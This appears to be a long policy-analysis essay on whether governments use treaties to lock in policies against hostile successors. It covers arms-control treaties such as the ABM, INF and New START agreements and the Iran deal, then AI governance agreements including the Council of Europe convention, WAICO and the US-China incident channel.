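Experience with investment treaties has led governments to write looser ones. Huikuri and Shim find that newer treaties have more flexible exit terms, and that countries that have faced more claims agree to shorter commitments. The Netherlands, which once promoted strict protection for investors, has changed its model treaty to leave more room for regulation. These changes make it easier to correct a mistake, but they also make it easier for a later government to abandon a sound policy it merely dislikes. An exception limited to public health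 or the environment weakens the commitment less than a right to leave at any time, but someone, usually a tribunal under an investment treaty, must decide whether a later government is using it honestly.

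## How does distrust between rival states limit lock-in?

A human rights treaty can restrain a country's later governments even if its neighbours refuse to be bound. Most of Europe's oldest democracies opposed a compulsory court in 1950, and Moravcsik asks in a footnote whether their reluctance might have weakened the system for new democracies. He doubts it, because an international rule seems to alert people at home to a violation whether or not other states accept enforcement. Italians, for example, would notice a cancelled election even if Denmark had not accepted the court.

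An arms limit loses much of its value if the rival cheats. If a government scraps its missiles while its rival secretly keeps some, the treaty has made the country less safe. That danger lasts longer when the treaty makes it harder for later governments to abandon the limit.

### Adding the rival to the calculation

In the earlier inequality, a government gained by joining a treaty if r · h · V, the expected gain from binding a hostile successor, exceeded the sovereignty cost S. An arms limit also carries the risk that the rival cheats, so the condition becomes:

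r · h · V − S − c · u · H > 0

Here c is the chance that the rival cheats, and u is the chance that its cheating goes undetected until it is too late to respond. H is the harm that would follow, in the same units as V. Like the original, this version is only an illustration.

With the earlier values (r = 0.5, h = 0.4, V = 100 and S = 5), the government gained 15. If c is 0.3, u is 0.5 and H is 120, the expected harm from cheating is 18, which turns that gain into a loss of 3. The table shows how the result changes if an easy exit halves both H and h, or if verification (the parties' checks on one another) cuts u to 0.1.

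| Terms of the treaty | Gain from binding successors | Sovereignty cost | Expected harm from cheating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard exit, weak verification | 20 | 5 | 18 | −3 |
| Easy exit, weak verification | 10 | 5 | 9 | −4 |
| Hard exit, good verification | 20 | 5 | 3.6 | 11.4 |
| Easy exit, good verification | 10 | 5 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

An exit that halves both the expected harm from the rival (H) and the gain from binding successors (h) cannot make a losing treaty worthwhile. If the harm is larger than the gain, halving both still leaves a loss. If the gain is larger, the exit gives up more than it saves. The exit has to protect the country against its rival more than it helps a hostile successor. If it cut H by three quarters but h by only one quarter, the total would be 5.5.

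A government may still have good reason to sign a treaty with a negative total, because the formula leaves out what it gains from the rival's restraint. That gain is usually the main reason to sign an arms treaty. If it were worth 10, even the treaty with a hard exit and weak verification would be worth 7. But the wish to bind successors would not justify joining by itself.

### Who decides when a state may leave?

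A government that fears both its rival and its domestic opponents wants a treaty exit that only a responsible successor would use, but arms treaties rarely provide one. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 both let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The state must give notice and explain its reasons, but it decides for itself whether the events justify withdrawal.

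Finke points out that states have disagreed about whether particular withdrawals were legitimate, such as North Korea's from the NPT. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect, and declared in 2003 that it was leaving at once. The United Nations has not recognised the withdrawal, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Negotiators could require an independent body to find that a state's rival had cheated before the state could leave the treaty. A later government hostile to the treaty would find this harder to abuse, but few governments would let outsiders decide when they may respond to a military threat. An investment tribunal can take five years to award compensation, and a state that suspects its rival of running a secret missile programme may not be able to wait that long.

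Some critics of arms control think governments leave treaties too late. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that the United States tends to overlook violations to protect the arms control process, and keeps complying with agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If this is right, a treaty that is politically hard to leave gives the rival an incentive to cheat.

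The same suspicion can help a successor who disliked the treaty from the start to leave it. Accusing the rival of cheating is a more respectable reason for leaving than wanting the banned weapons, and voters can rarely check the accusation because the evidence is often secret. A government that joins an arms treaty therefore cannot control whether its successors will have a good excuse to leave, because that depends partly on what the rival does and partly on what people believe the rival is doing.

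### When inspections are themselves a threat

In the table, better verification improves the total far more than an easier exit does, but states often refuse it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why, using a model in which one state may arm and another tries to find out. If spies and satellites are likely enough to catch cheating, the two can agree on a limit without inspections. Otherwise, a limit requires the state that might arm to let in inspectors, who may also learn which bases are weakly defended or how many permitted weapons it has.

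Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Suppose inspections would deter cheating only if they had at least an 80 per cent chance of catching it, but any with more than a 60 per cent chance would also reveal how to win a war. No level of inspection would then satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman show that without this trade-off a deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was, because the parties could add inspectors until they were sure to catch it.

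In the earlier example, verification raised the total to 11.4. If the inspectors' discoveries exposed the government to an expected harm of 15, the total would fall to −3.6, slightly worse than with weak verification. Later governments could not undo this harm by leaving the treaty, because the rival would keep the information it had gained.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods, including the years between the world wars. The great powers then limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could quickly be put to military use, so any limit would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspections partly because they could reveal that its military stocks had fallen dangerously low, and France might then stop believing Britain's promise to defend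 it against Germany.

In the 1990s, for example, the United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up weapons of mass destruction, but it was also helping Iraqis who were trying to overthrow him. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so searching it would have shown inspectors how to reach him, and the CIA had already penetrated the inspection teams. When Saddam obstructed the inspectors, American officials took it as a sign that he was still hiding something, although Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996.

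The same problem nearly prevented the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The missiles were mobile, so satellites could not reliably count them. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. American negotiators later proposed stationing inspectors at a single production site, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

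Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to these safer inspections and to a Soviet judgement that openness would embarrass the army more than weaken it. But the Soviets made that judgement under Mikhail Gorbachev, who also had other reasons to want an agreement, so the evidence does not show that safer inspections alone would have persuaded an earlier Soviet leader.

### Do elections make a state's promises less reliable?

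A government that is likely to lose power wants to bind its successors, but a rival then has reason to doubt that the promise will last. For the rival, this likely turnover raises c. Research on alliances provides some evidence on whether the doubt is justified, although allies have fewer reasons to cheat each other than rivals do.

Some governments seem to choose alliances with their successors in mind. *Democratic Reliability, Precommitment of Successor Governments, and the Choice of Alliance Commitment* (Mattes, 2012) compares defence pacts, which commit a country to fight for its ally, with consultation pacts, which only commit it to talk. In data from 1945 to 2003, governments were more likely to choose a defence pact if they expected to lose power soon, if their likely successors disagreed with them about the alliance, and if the drawbacks of binding themselves were not too great. This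 is close to what the original inequality predicts.

*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel 2009) examines alliances between two states from 1919 to 2001. It finds that when a new leader relied on different domestic supporters from the last one, a non-democracy became more likely to break an alliance early, but the change made no difference in democracies.

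Leeds and Mattes (2022) found in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* that democracies were also steadier in their UN votes and economic sanctions, but not in trade policy. A rival may therefore overestimate the risk that an election will change a state's policy and underestimate the risk that a palace coup will. However, democracies may be steadier in their alliances because they choose ones that most of their parties already support.

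Formal treaties do not appear to protect alliances from breach better than less formal written agreements do. Among about 300 two-member alliances formed between 1816 and 1989, those based on formal treaties were no less likely to end in a breach. Governments may have used formal treaties where they thought a breach was more likely, which would hide some of the treaties' effect, but the finding gives little reason to rely on ratification alone.

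New leaders do not always break their predecessors' promises. Many countries that joined the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 later pulled out their troops. *Paths towards coalition defection* finds that a change of leader led to early withdrawal only where the new leader was on the left and no election was approaching. Often, the leader who had sent the troops also brought them home.

Leadership turnover can help rivals cooperate. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* models foreign governments that refuse to cooperate with a leader who cheats but resume once that leader has gone. Citizens then have a reason to remove the leader, as long as doing so would not hurt them more than the loss of cooperation. On this view, a better government can restore a treaty that a bad one broke. But this works only if the rival blames the leader rather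 than the state. *A certain gamble* (2023) argues that a rivalry should end only when the rival's governing institutions change, not just its leader's preferences.

Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, also suggests that a rival's volatility can make agreement more likely. A state that is almost certain its rival will cheat signs nothing. A new leader or unrest in the rival state may make it less certain, and an agreement with intrusive inspections then becomes worth the risk. In 1987 American officials argued over whether the Soviet Union's new leaders were sincere, while Soviet advisers studied Ronald Reagan's falling popularity after the Republicans lost the Senate. Vaynman thinks this uncertainty on both sides probably helped to produce the INF Treaty.

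Her argument explains why rivals sign agreements, but not why later governments keep them. Political change might make an arms treaty possible, and further political change might end it.

### Two missile treaties and two American successors

The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles so that neither superpower could hope to attack first and then block the other's retaliation. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that Richard Nixon's administration wanted a mixture of disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union. The treaty also constrained later presidents for nearly thirty years, although that was not one of these aims.

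The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty came under the most strain under Reagan. In 1985, two years after he announced a plan for missile defences in space, his administration claimed that the treaty allowed far more testing than earlier governments had thought. Congress refused to pay for tests that broke the traditional reading. During the same period, the Soviet Union was building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in breach of the treaty. American satellites spotted the radar years before it could operate, and the Soviet Union admitted the breach in 1989 and eventually dismantled the radar. Although the Soviet Union had cheated, u was low and the treaty survived.

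George W. Bush, who had campaigned for missile defence, withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He gave six months' notice in December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. He cited the danger from terrorists and hostile states that might acquire long-range missiles, and did not base his case on Russian cheating. The clause that protected the United States against unforeseen threats thus also allowed a president who disliked the treaty to end it. The day after the American exit, Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

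Cheating played a larger part in the end of the INF Treaty. Inspections ended in 2001, as the parties had agreed, and according to the United States, Russia secretly began developing a banned cruise missile a few years later. Barack Obama's administration accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but stayed in the treaty. Russia denied the charge and kept the missile. The United States was therefore observing a limit that it believed Russia had broken, which is the danger that critics of firm commitments describe.

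Donald Trump's administration gave notice in February 2019 that it would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and it left that August. NATO's members agreed that Russia had broken the treaty, so the accusation was more than a pretext. But Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, had argued in 2011 that the treaty should either include more countries or end, three years before the United States publicly accused Russia. The administration also wanted the banned missiles to counter China, which had never joined the treaty. Russia's violation gave the administration a justification its allies would accept, but may only have hastened a withdrawal that would have happened anyway.

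### Iran's demand for a guarantee

When Iran agreed to the nuclear deal of July 2015, it had more reason to fear the next American election than American cheating. It accepted limits on enriching uranium in return for relief from sanctions. As with the Paris Agreement, Obama did not seek the Senate's approval. In March 2015, during the negotiations, 47 Republican senators published a letter telling Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen".

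International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal's limits, but Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. Iran waited a year before it began to exceed the limits. Verification had worked, but it could not protect Iran from a later US government that left openly. In the extended condition, low u reduces the harm from hidden cheating but not from open withdrawal.

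When Joe Biden's administration tried to revive the nuclear deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran demanded a guarantee that no later president would leave again. Biden could not give one, since presidents can in practice leave even a treaty that the Senate has approved. According to press reports, Iran therefore wanted to store its advanced centrifuges under seal instead of destroying them, so that it could quickly resume enrichment if the United States left.

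This would have given a later president a reason to stay in the deal, but it would also have made it more dangerous for the United States if Iran cheated. A state that doubts its rival's next government will keep its promises will want to retain its means of retaliation, which gives the rival a reason to distrust it. The talks stalled in September 2022 over several disputes, so the missing guarantee was probably only one reason they failed.

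### How New START ended

The New START treaty could end without notice of withdrawal because it had an expiry date. Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed it in 2010. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), it limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. It was due to expire on 5 February 2021, but the parties could extend it once by up to five years.

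Trump's first administration ended without agreeing an extension. Biden, who took over sixteen days before the deadline, extended the treaty for the full five years. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* says some experts, including Victoria Nuland, who later joined Biden's administration, had wanted a shorter extension that depended on Russia negotiating about other weapons. A shorter extension would have kept more pressure on Russia, but the full five years protected the limits throughout Biden's term and the first year of the next administration.

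Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, saying Russia could not admit American inspectors while NATO openly sought its defeat in Ukraine. This is the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, although Putin may also have wanted to punish the United States for helping Ukraine. Both governments said they would still observe the treaty's numerical limits.

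New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump did not accept. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Trump called the treaty a "bad deal" that was being "grossly violated". The under secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, objected that the treaty bound only Russia and the United States while China was building up its forces.

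China's buildup was a serious objection to keeping the nuclear limits. Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that China's arsenal had grown from 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. But the United States and Russia each still had about 4,000, so China's growth alone did not require the United States to abandon the limits at once.

An end date protects a country from being tied indefinitely to a rival it distrusts, or to a limit that a third country ignores. But it also lets a later government that opposes the policy end it by doing nothing. To leave a treaty of unlimited duration, that government would have to announce its exit and defend the decision. After New START lapsed, supporters of its limits needed both governments to agree to restore them.

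The United States and Russia have made little progress on arms control. In September 2026 the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026). In November the American ambassador to NATO said that a treaty covering all the nuclear powers was possible (RIA Novosti, 2026), but China has refused to take part.

### Why five countries left the landmine ban

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines between December 2025 and February 2026. They had joined between 2003 and 2012. Russia, the country they feared, never joined, so it had not violated the treaty, but its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 persuaded them that they might need mines to defend their borders.

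These exits differ from the usual case, in which a hostile successor reverses an earlier government's policy. The Finnish parliament voted to leave by 157 to 18, so most of the opposition agreed with the government. A treaty can hardly protect a policy when nearly all the main parties have changed their minds, and it probably should not. In the terms of the earlier discussion of mistaken policies, these governments had come to believe that V was negative.

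The mine-ban treaty's exit terms may have hastened the decision to leave. A member can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice ends, it must stay until the war is over. The drafters wanted to stop states from dropping the ban when they were most tempted to use mines. But the rule also gives a country that fears an invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine could not leave during its war with Russia, so in July 2025 it announced it was suspending the treaty. Several other members objected that the treaty does not allow this.

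Finland had destroyed about a million mines under the ban by the end of 2015, so leaving the treaty did not restore its old defences. Destroying weapons can delay a reversal even after the legal commitment ends, but not for long if the country can make or buy new ones.

### Agreements between rivals that lasted

Egypt's 1979 peace treaty with Israel has survived something close to a hostile successor government. Anwar Sadat signed it, and Egyptian extremists murdered him two years later. In 2012 Egyptians elected Mohamed Morsi from the Muslim Brotherhood, which had long opposed the treaty, but he kept it. The treaty limits Egyptian forces in the Sinai desert, where tanks are easy to see, and an international force has monitored both sides since 1982. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party can ease the conflict between openness and security, because it can report violations without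 passing on other secrets.

Egypt also risked losing about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid. Morsi was in office for only a year, and the army, which benefited from the aid, kept control of most security policy. His restraint is therefore weak evidence that the treaty would have constrained a president who had the army's loyalty.

Argentina and Brazil agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. Both had recently emerged from military rule, and both armed forces had been involved in secret nuclear work, so their civilian presidents had reason to want a check on their own generals as well as on the neighbouring country. In this case, lock-in and arms control supported each other. Left-wing and right-wing governments in both countries have kept the arrangement. When Brazil opened an enrichment plant in the 2000s, it protected its secrets by screening parts of its centrifuges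 from international inspectors. But the rivalry had begun to fade before 1991, so later governments may have had little wish to leave.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 lasted through the Cold War and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Britain and Argentina stayed in it when they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982. It bans military bases and lets the states that run it inspect one another's stations at any time. These inspections are far more intrusive than any the superpowers accepted in their missile factories, but a research station contains few military secrets, and a government would gain little by hiding some weapons there.

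India and Pakistan have also kept a modest 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear sites. They exchange lists of the sites every January, and kept doing so after the Kargil war and Pakistan's military coup in 1999. The agreement needs no inspectors because an attack on a reactor would be immediately obvious. It also doesn't limit either side's weapons, so keeping the promise doesn't weaken one government if the other is preparing to break it.

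## Have governments used AI agreements to bind their successors?

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed executive order 14110, the US government's first broad attempt to control frontier AI. Donald Trump had promised to cancel it, and he revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office.

The order's strictest duties fell on companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold outside experts thought no existing model had reached. These companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, safety test results and precautions against theft. These duties ended with the order. The department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not issued it when Trump took office.

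Other work begun under Biden survived. Companies could still use the guidance on testing AI systems that officials had already published. The Commerce Department kept its AI Safety Institute, which tests new models under voluntary agreements with developers, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Federal agencies kept their chief AI officers and some special checks on high-risk uses, partly because a statute that Trump could not revoke required guidance on agencies' use of AI. The main change was the end of requirements on companies.

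A treaty might have protected the duty to report. The United States had signed a treaty on AI less than five months before the order ended.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain, the European Union and seven other countries signed that day. Members must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, give people a way to complain if an AI system violates their rights, and consider whether to ban some uses.

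These duties apply in full only to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures", and declares which it has chosen. It can change that declaration at any time, so a later government could loosen the rules for companies without leaving the convention. Members need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security. The convention does not cover national defence, and it mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use.

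Enforcement is light. Members report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss how they are carrying out the convention but cannot penalise them. There is no court, and governments are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. A member can leave on about three months' notice, a shorter period than in most of the agreements in Koremenos and Nau's sample.

The convention will enter into force about three months after five parties have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe member states. By March 2026, 18 countries and the EU had signed it, but none had ratified it (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, 2026). By September, only the EU had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Since the EU is not a Council of Europe member state, the convention still needed four more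 ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

The EU's ratification looks more like screening than lock-in, because the EU already had stricter rules of its own. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and, as Golpayegani and colleagues explain, applies to governments and companies in every member country without needing national legislation. A new government in Warsaw or Rome that disliked the Act would have to persuade enough other governments and the European Parliament to change it, or leave the EU. The Act therefore binds national successors more firmly than the convention does. But this follows from EU membership, and the case for the Act rested largely on having one set of rules across the single market, so the Act is weak evidence that governments wanted to bind their domestic opponents.

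### Why did the United States sign?

The United States signed two months before an election that could return Trump to power, and the Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order. Judging by timing alone, the signing looks like an attempt at lock-in.

The date is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because 5 September was the first day anyone could sign. Britain signed that day too, only two months after its Labour government had won a large majority. Georgia and Moldova also signed, and both had elections due in October. Both are newer democracies, which Moravcsik's account predicts would sign, but the Council of Europe's own legal advisers had asked Georgia's government to repeal its recent law against foreign-funded organisations. It is hard to believe that this government wanted to protect rights from its successors.

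The actions of American officials before and after signing are better evidence. According to press reports, they pushed during the negotiations to let states exempt private companies from the convention. A government trying to restrain a hostile successor should have wanted them covered. Biden also never sent the convention to the Senate. He had little hope of winning the two-thirds vote he needed there, but without ratification the United States had only the weak duty of a signatory, which a new government can easily end.

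Even full ratification would have done little to protect the order. The order mainly required companies to report on models during training, a stage the convention mostly leaves out, and Trump could have claimed that voluntary testing was an "appropriate measure" for companies. So h in the earlier inequality was close to zero. If the chance of a Trump victory was 0.5 and Biden valued the order's survival at 100, a treaty that raised the order's chance of surviving a Trump victory by 1 percentage point would have been worth only 0.5 to him.

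But signing required almost nothing of Biden's officials, so they might have done it in the hope of a little protection against later reversal. Internal records could show this. The publicly known facts fit a simpler explanation, that they wanted credit for supporting the first international AI treaty without accepting much constraint.

The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio summarises, calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but for now mainly lets governments announce what they stand for. One reason he gives for slow ratification is that parliaments and ministries must check their domestic law first. Another is that once the convention enters into force, the conference of the parties will start interpreting it and may develop expectations that governments cannot fully predict. A government that feared its successors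 would reverse its policies would see those expectations as a reason to ratify.

### Declarations without obligations

Most other international agreements on AI are not treaties. All 38 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and eight other countries have adopted its recommendation on AI, and 193 countries have adopted one from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. Golpayegani and colleagues classify both as political commitments with no legal force. The same is true of the declarations governments have issued at AI summits since 2023.

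At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to work together on the risks. At the Paris summit in February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office, the United States refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Its signature at Bletchley did not legally prevent it from refusing. Britain also refused, although Labour, which had replaced the Conservatives since Bletchley, had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. This kind of consensus can therefore break down even when a new government is not hostile to regulation.

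In September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the EU launched a much more demanding declaration, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The countries represented include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to the Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. The leaders call for companies to publish safety protocols, for mandatory testing and outside review, and for governments to report serious incidents to one another. They also want the UN to consider a body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems reach certain capability levels.

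Such a body might make it harder for a later government to abandon limits on AI, but the Call does not create one, and a successor can drop its support by saying nothing more about it. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, did not sign, nor did Britain, India, Japan or South Korea. Most of the signatories have no leading AI company to restrain at home, so the Call is easier to explain as an attempt to influence the countries that do than as an attempt to bind the signatories' own successors.

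### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has instead founded an international organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Eight more countries, including Iran, Sudan, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of July, and the total later reached 38.

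The standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman quoted by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) said China was the first country to ratify and would press ahead with getting the organisation running. Russia's prime minister then signed a decree accepting the agreement, the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported on 18 November. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so the date may apply only to Russia's acceptance.

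WAICO's founding agreement is a treaty, but its reported tasks would hardly restrict its members. Klerk.ru lists exchanging experience and technology, aligning national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and bringing AI into industry and medicine. Even if the exit terms turned out to be strict, a later government that remained a member would have few limits on AI to obey.

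WAICO's membership also doesn't fit the lock-in explanation well. Moravcsik expects the keenest members to be democracies that are unsure of surviving, but many of WAICO's founders are authoritarian states whose rulers do not expect to lose an election. Brazil is an exception, since it signed less than three months before its October 2026 presidential election, but it had no limit on frontier AI for the agreement to protect. A government might still want to lock in friendly relations with China, but that is a different policy from restraint on AI.

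### What the United States and China have agreed

Biden's officials held talks on AI with China in Geneva in May 2024, but there was no second round. In November that year, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (Volný, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Their agreement was a statement of intent with no means of checking compliance.

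Under Trump, the talks started over. In September 2026 his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. That same week, Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Xi's visit to Washington then ended without a formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

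Each government instead published its own summary, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American version announces a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Under both, the two countries will exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by November, and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither version limits what a country may build or sets a consequence for not reporting an incident.

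It was also unclear what would count as an incident. The Tribune contrasts the channel with the 1963 hotline, set up when both superpowers knew what a nuclear emergency looked like. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Biden's order had created a small part of such a system in the US, but it covered training and safety tests rather than accidents. An American law requiring companies to report incidents would probably do more than the September summaries to keep the channel useful under a later president.

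Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in November Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel and expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. That meeting may have been the exchange they had promised to hold by November, since The Tribune had expected the two to coincide.

The next day Bessent said in an interview that the presidents had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. The Chinese account was vaguer. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says only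 that the two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would check on the other.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, a change from his earlier argument that regulation would help China win. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of the guardrails' content or timing. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

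Nothing Trump has said about AI suggests that he is thinking about his successors, though his party's recent losses in the midterm elections might give him a reason to. In Shenzhen he told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That promise depends on both leaders staying in power, so it does not bind their successors.

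### Prestige, influence, access and coordination

If governments had used these agreements to lock in policies, those most afraid of reversal would likely have joined first and asked for the strictest terms. Some would likely also have mentioned their successors, as the Italian and French delegates did in 1949 and 1950. The table compares the agreements and lists the motive that seems to explain each one best.

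| Agreement | Legal form | Latest status | Likeliest main motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty | Not in force; only the EU had ratified by September 2026 | Prestige |
| Summit declarations | Political statements | Not binding | Prestige and coordination |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Political statement | Proposals only | Influence over rules |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Treaty | 38 signatories; China and Russia have approved it | Influence for China, access to technology for many others |
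| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Political understanding | Under construction in November 2026 | Coordination |

Prestige explains why governments sign quickly and ratify slowly, since most of the publicity comes with the signature, but it does not explain very well why they would set up a channel to warn each other of AI incidents. A warning that a rogue AI system is attacking hospitals is useful even if the public never hears about it, and both countries gain if it helps them avoid a war that neither wants. Such coordination can survive changes of government without a treaty to force it, because later leaders have the same interest in it.

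China's part in WAICO is easier to explain as a way to gain influence than as an attempt to bind future Chinese governments. China proposed the organisation, hosts it in Shanghai and keeps its founding documents. Many of the other members want access to technology. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, another founding member, warned at the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

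The United States offers its own access through Pax Silica, a group it leads on AI supply chains. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* counts 26 signatories and says the group's San Francisco Declaration, which ten of them signed in November 2026, is non-binding. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, and its leadership also supported the Call for Control. A government trying to lock in one AI policy would be unlikely to back all three, but one that wants good relations with everybody might well do so.

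This test may miss governments that want to bind their successors but have no treaty strong enough to do it, because the most powerful states refuse to create one. The absence of strong terms would then reflect American and Chinese preferences rather than everyone else's. But these governments could still have ratified the Council of Europe convention quickly, and no country that signed it did so in its first two years. Many governments also had no limits on frontier AI to lock in, since few outside the EU had adopted any when the convention opened for signature.

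### Trade rules that may lock in less regulation

Trade agreements contain older and firmer commitments on software, but these may lock in limits on regulation rather than regulation itself. Article 19.16 of the USMCA bars member countries from demanding "transfer of, or access to" a program's source code (the text that programmers write) as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using that software. The ban also covers "an algorithm expressed in that source code", and applies to software owned by people or companies from the other two countries.

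The main exception lets a regulator or court obtain the code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", provided it guards against leaks. The agreement also has general exceptions, including one for measures necessary to protect life and health, and a broad exception for national security. An earlier version of the clause, in the Pacific trade agreement now called the CPTPP, is narrower, covering only mass-market software and excluding software used for critical infrastructure.

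If a Canadian government required every frontier AI developer to hand over its source code before selling a model in Canada, applying that rule to an American company would probably breach the clause unless an exception covered it. Canadian investigators could still demand the relevant code if a model caused an accident, and Canada could require developers to submit their models for testing without asking for code.

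Critics argue that the exceptions apply too late. In a 2021 study for Germany's federation of consumer organisations, the legal scholar Kristina Irion examined a similar clause that the EU was then promoting. She warned that such clauses could hinder independent audits, which may require access to code before anyone has reason to suspect a breach. The USMCA's exception mentions regulators and courts but not outside researchers. A government could invoke the general exceptions, but it would then have to persuade a panel that its measure was necessary, and the prospect of a dispute might deter it.

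Supporters reply that source code is among a software company's most valuable secrets, and that some governments have demanded it to pass it to local competitors. They also argue that the exceptions leave regulators enough room. The word "examination" could include a routine check before release, although "specific" suggests a particular case. No trade panel has settled the question for AI.

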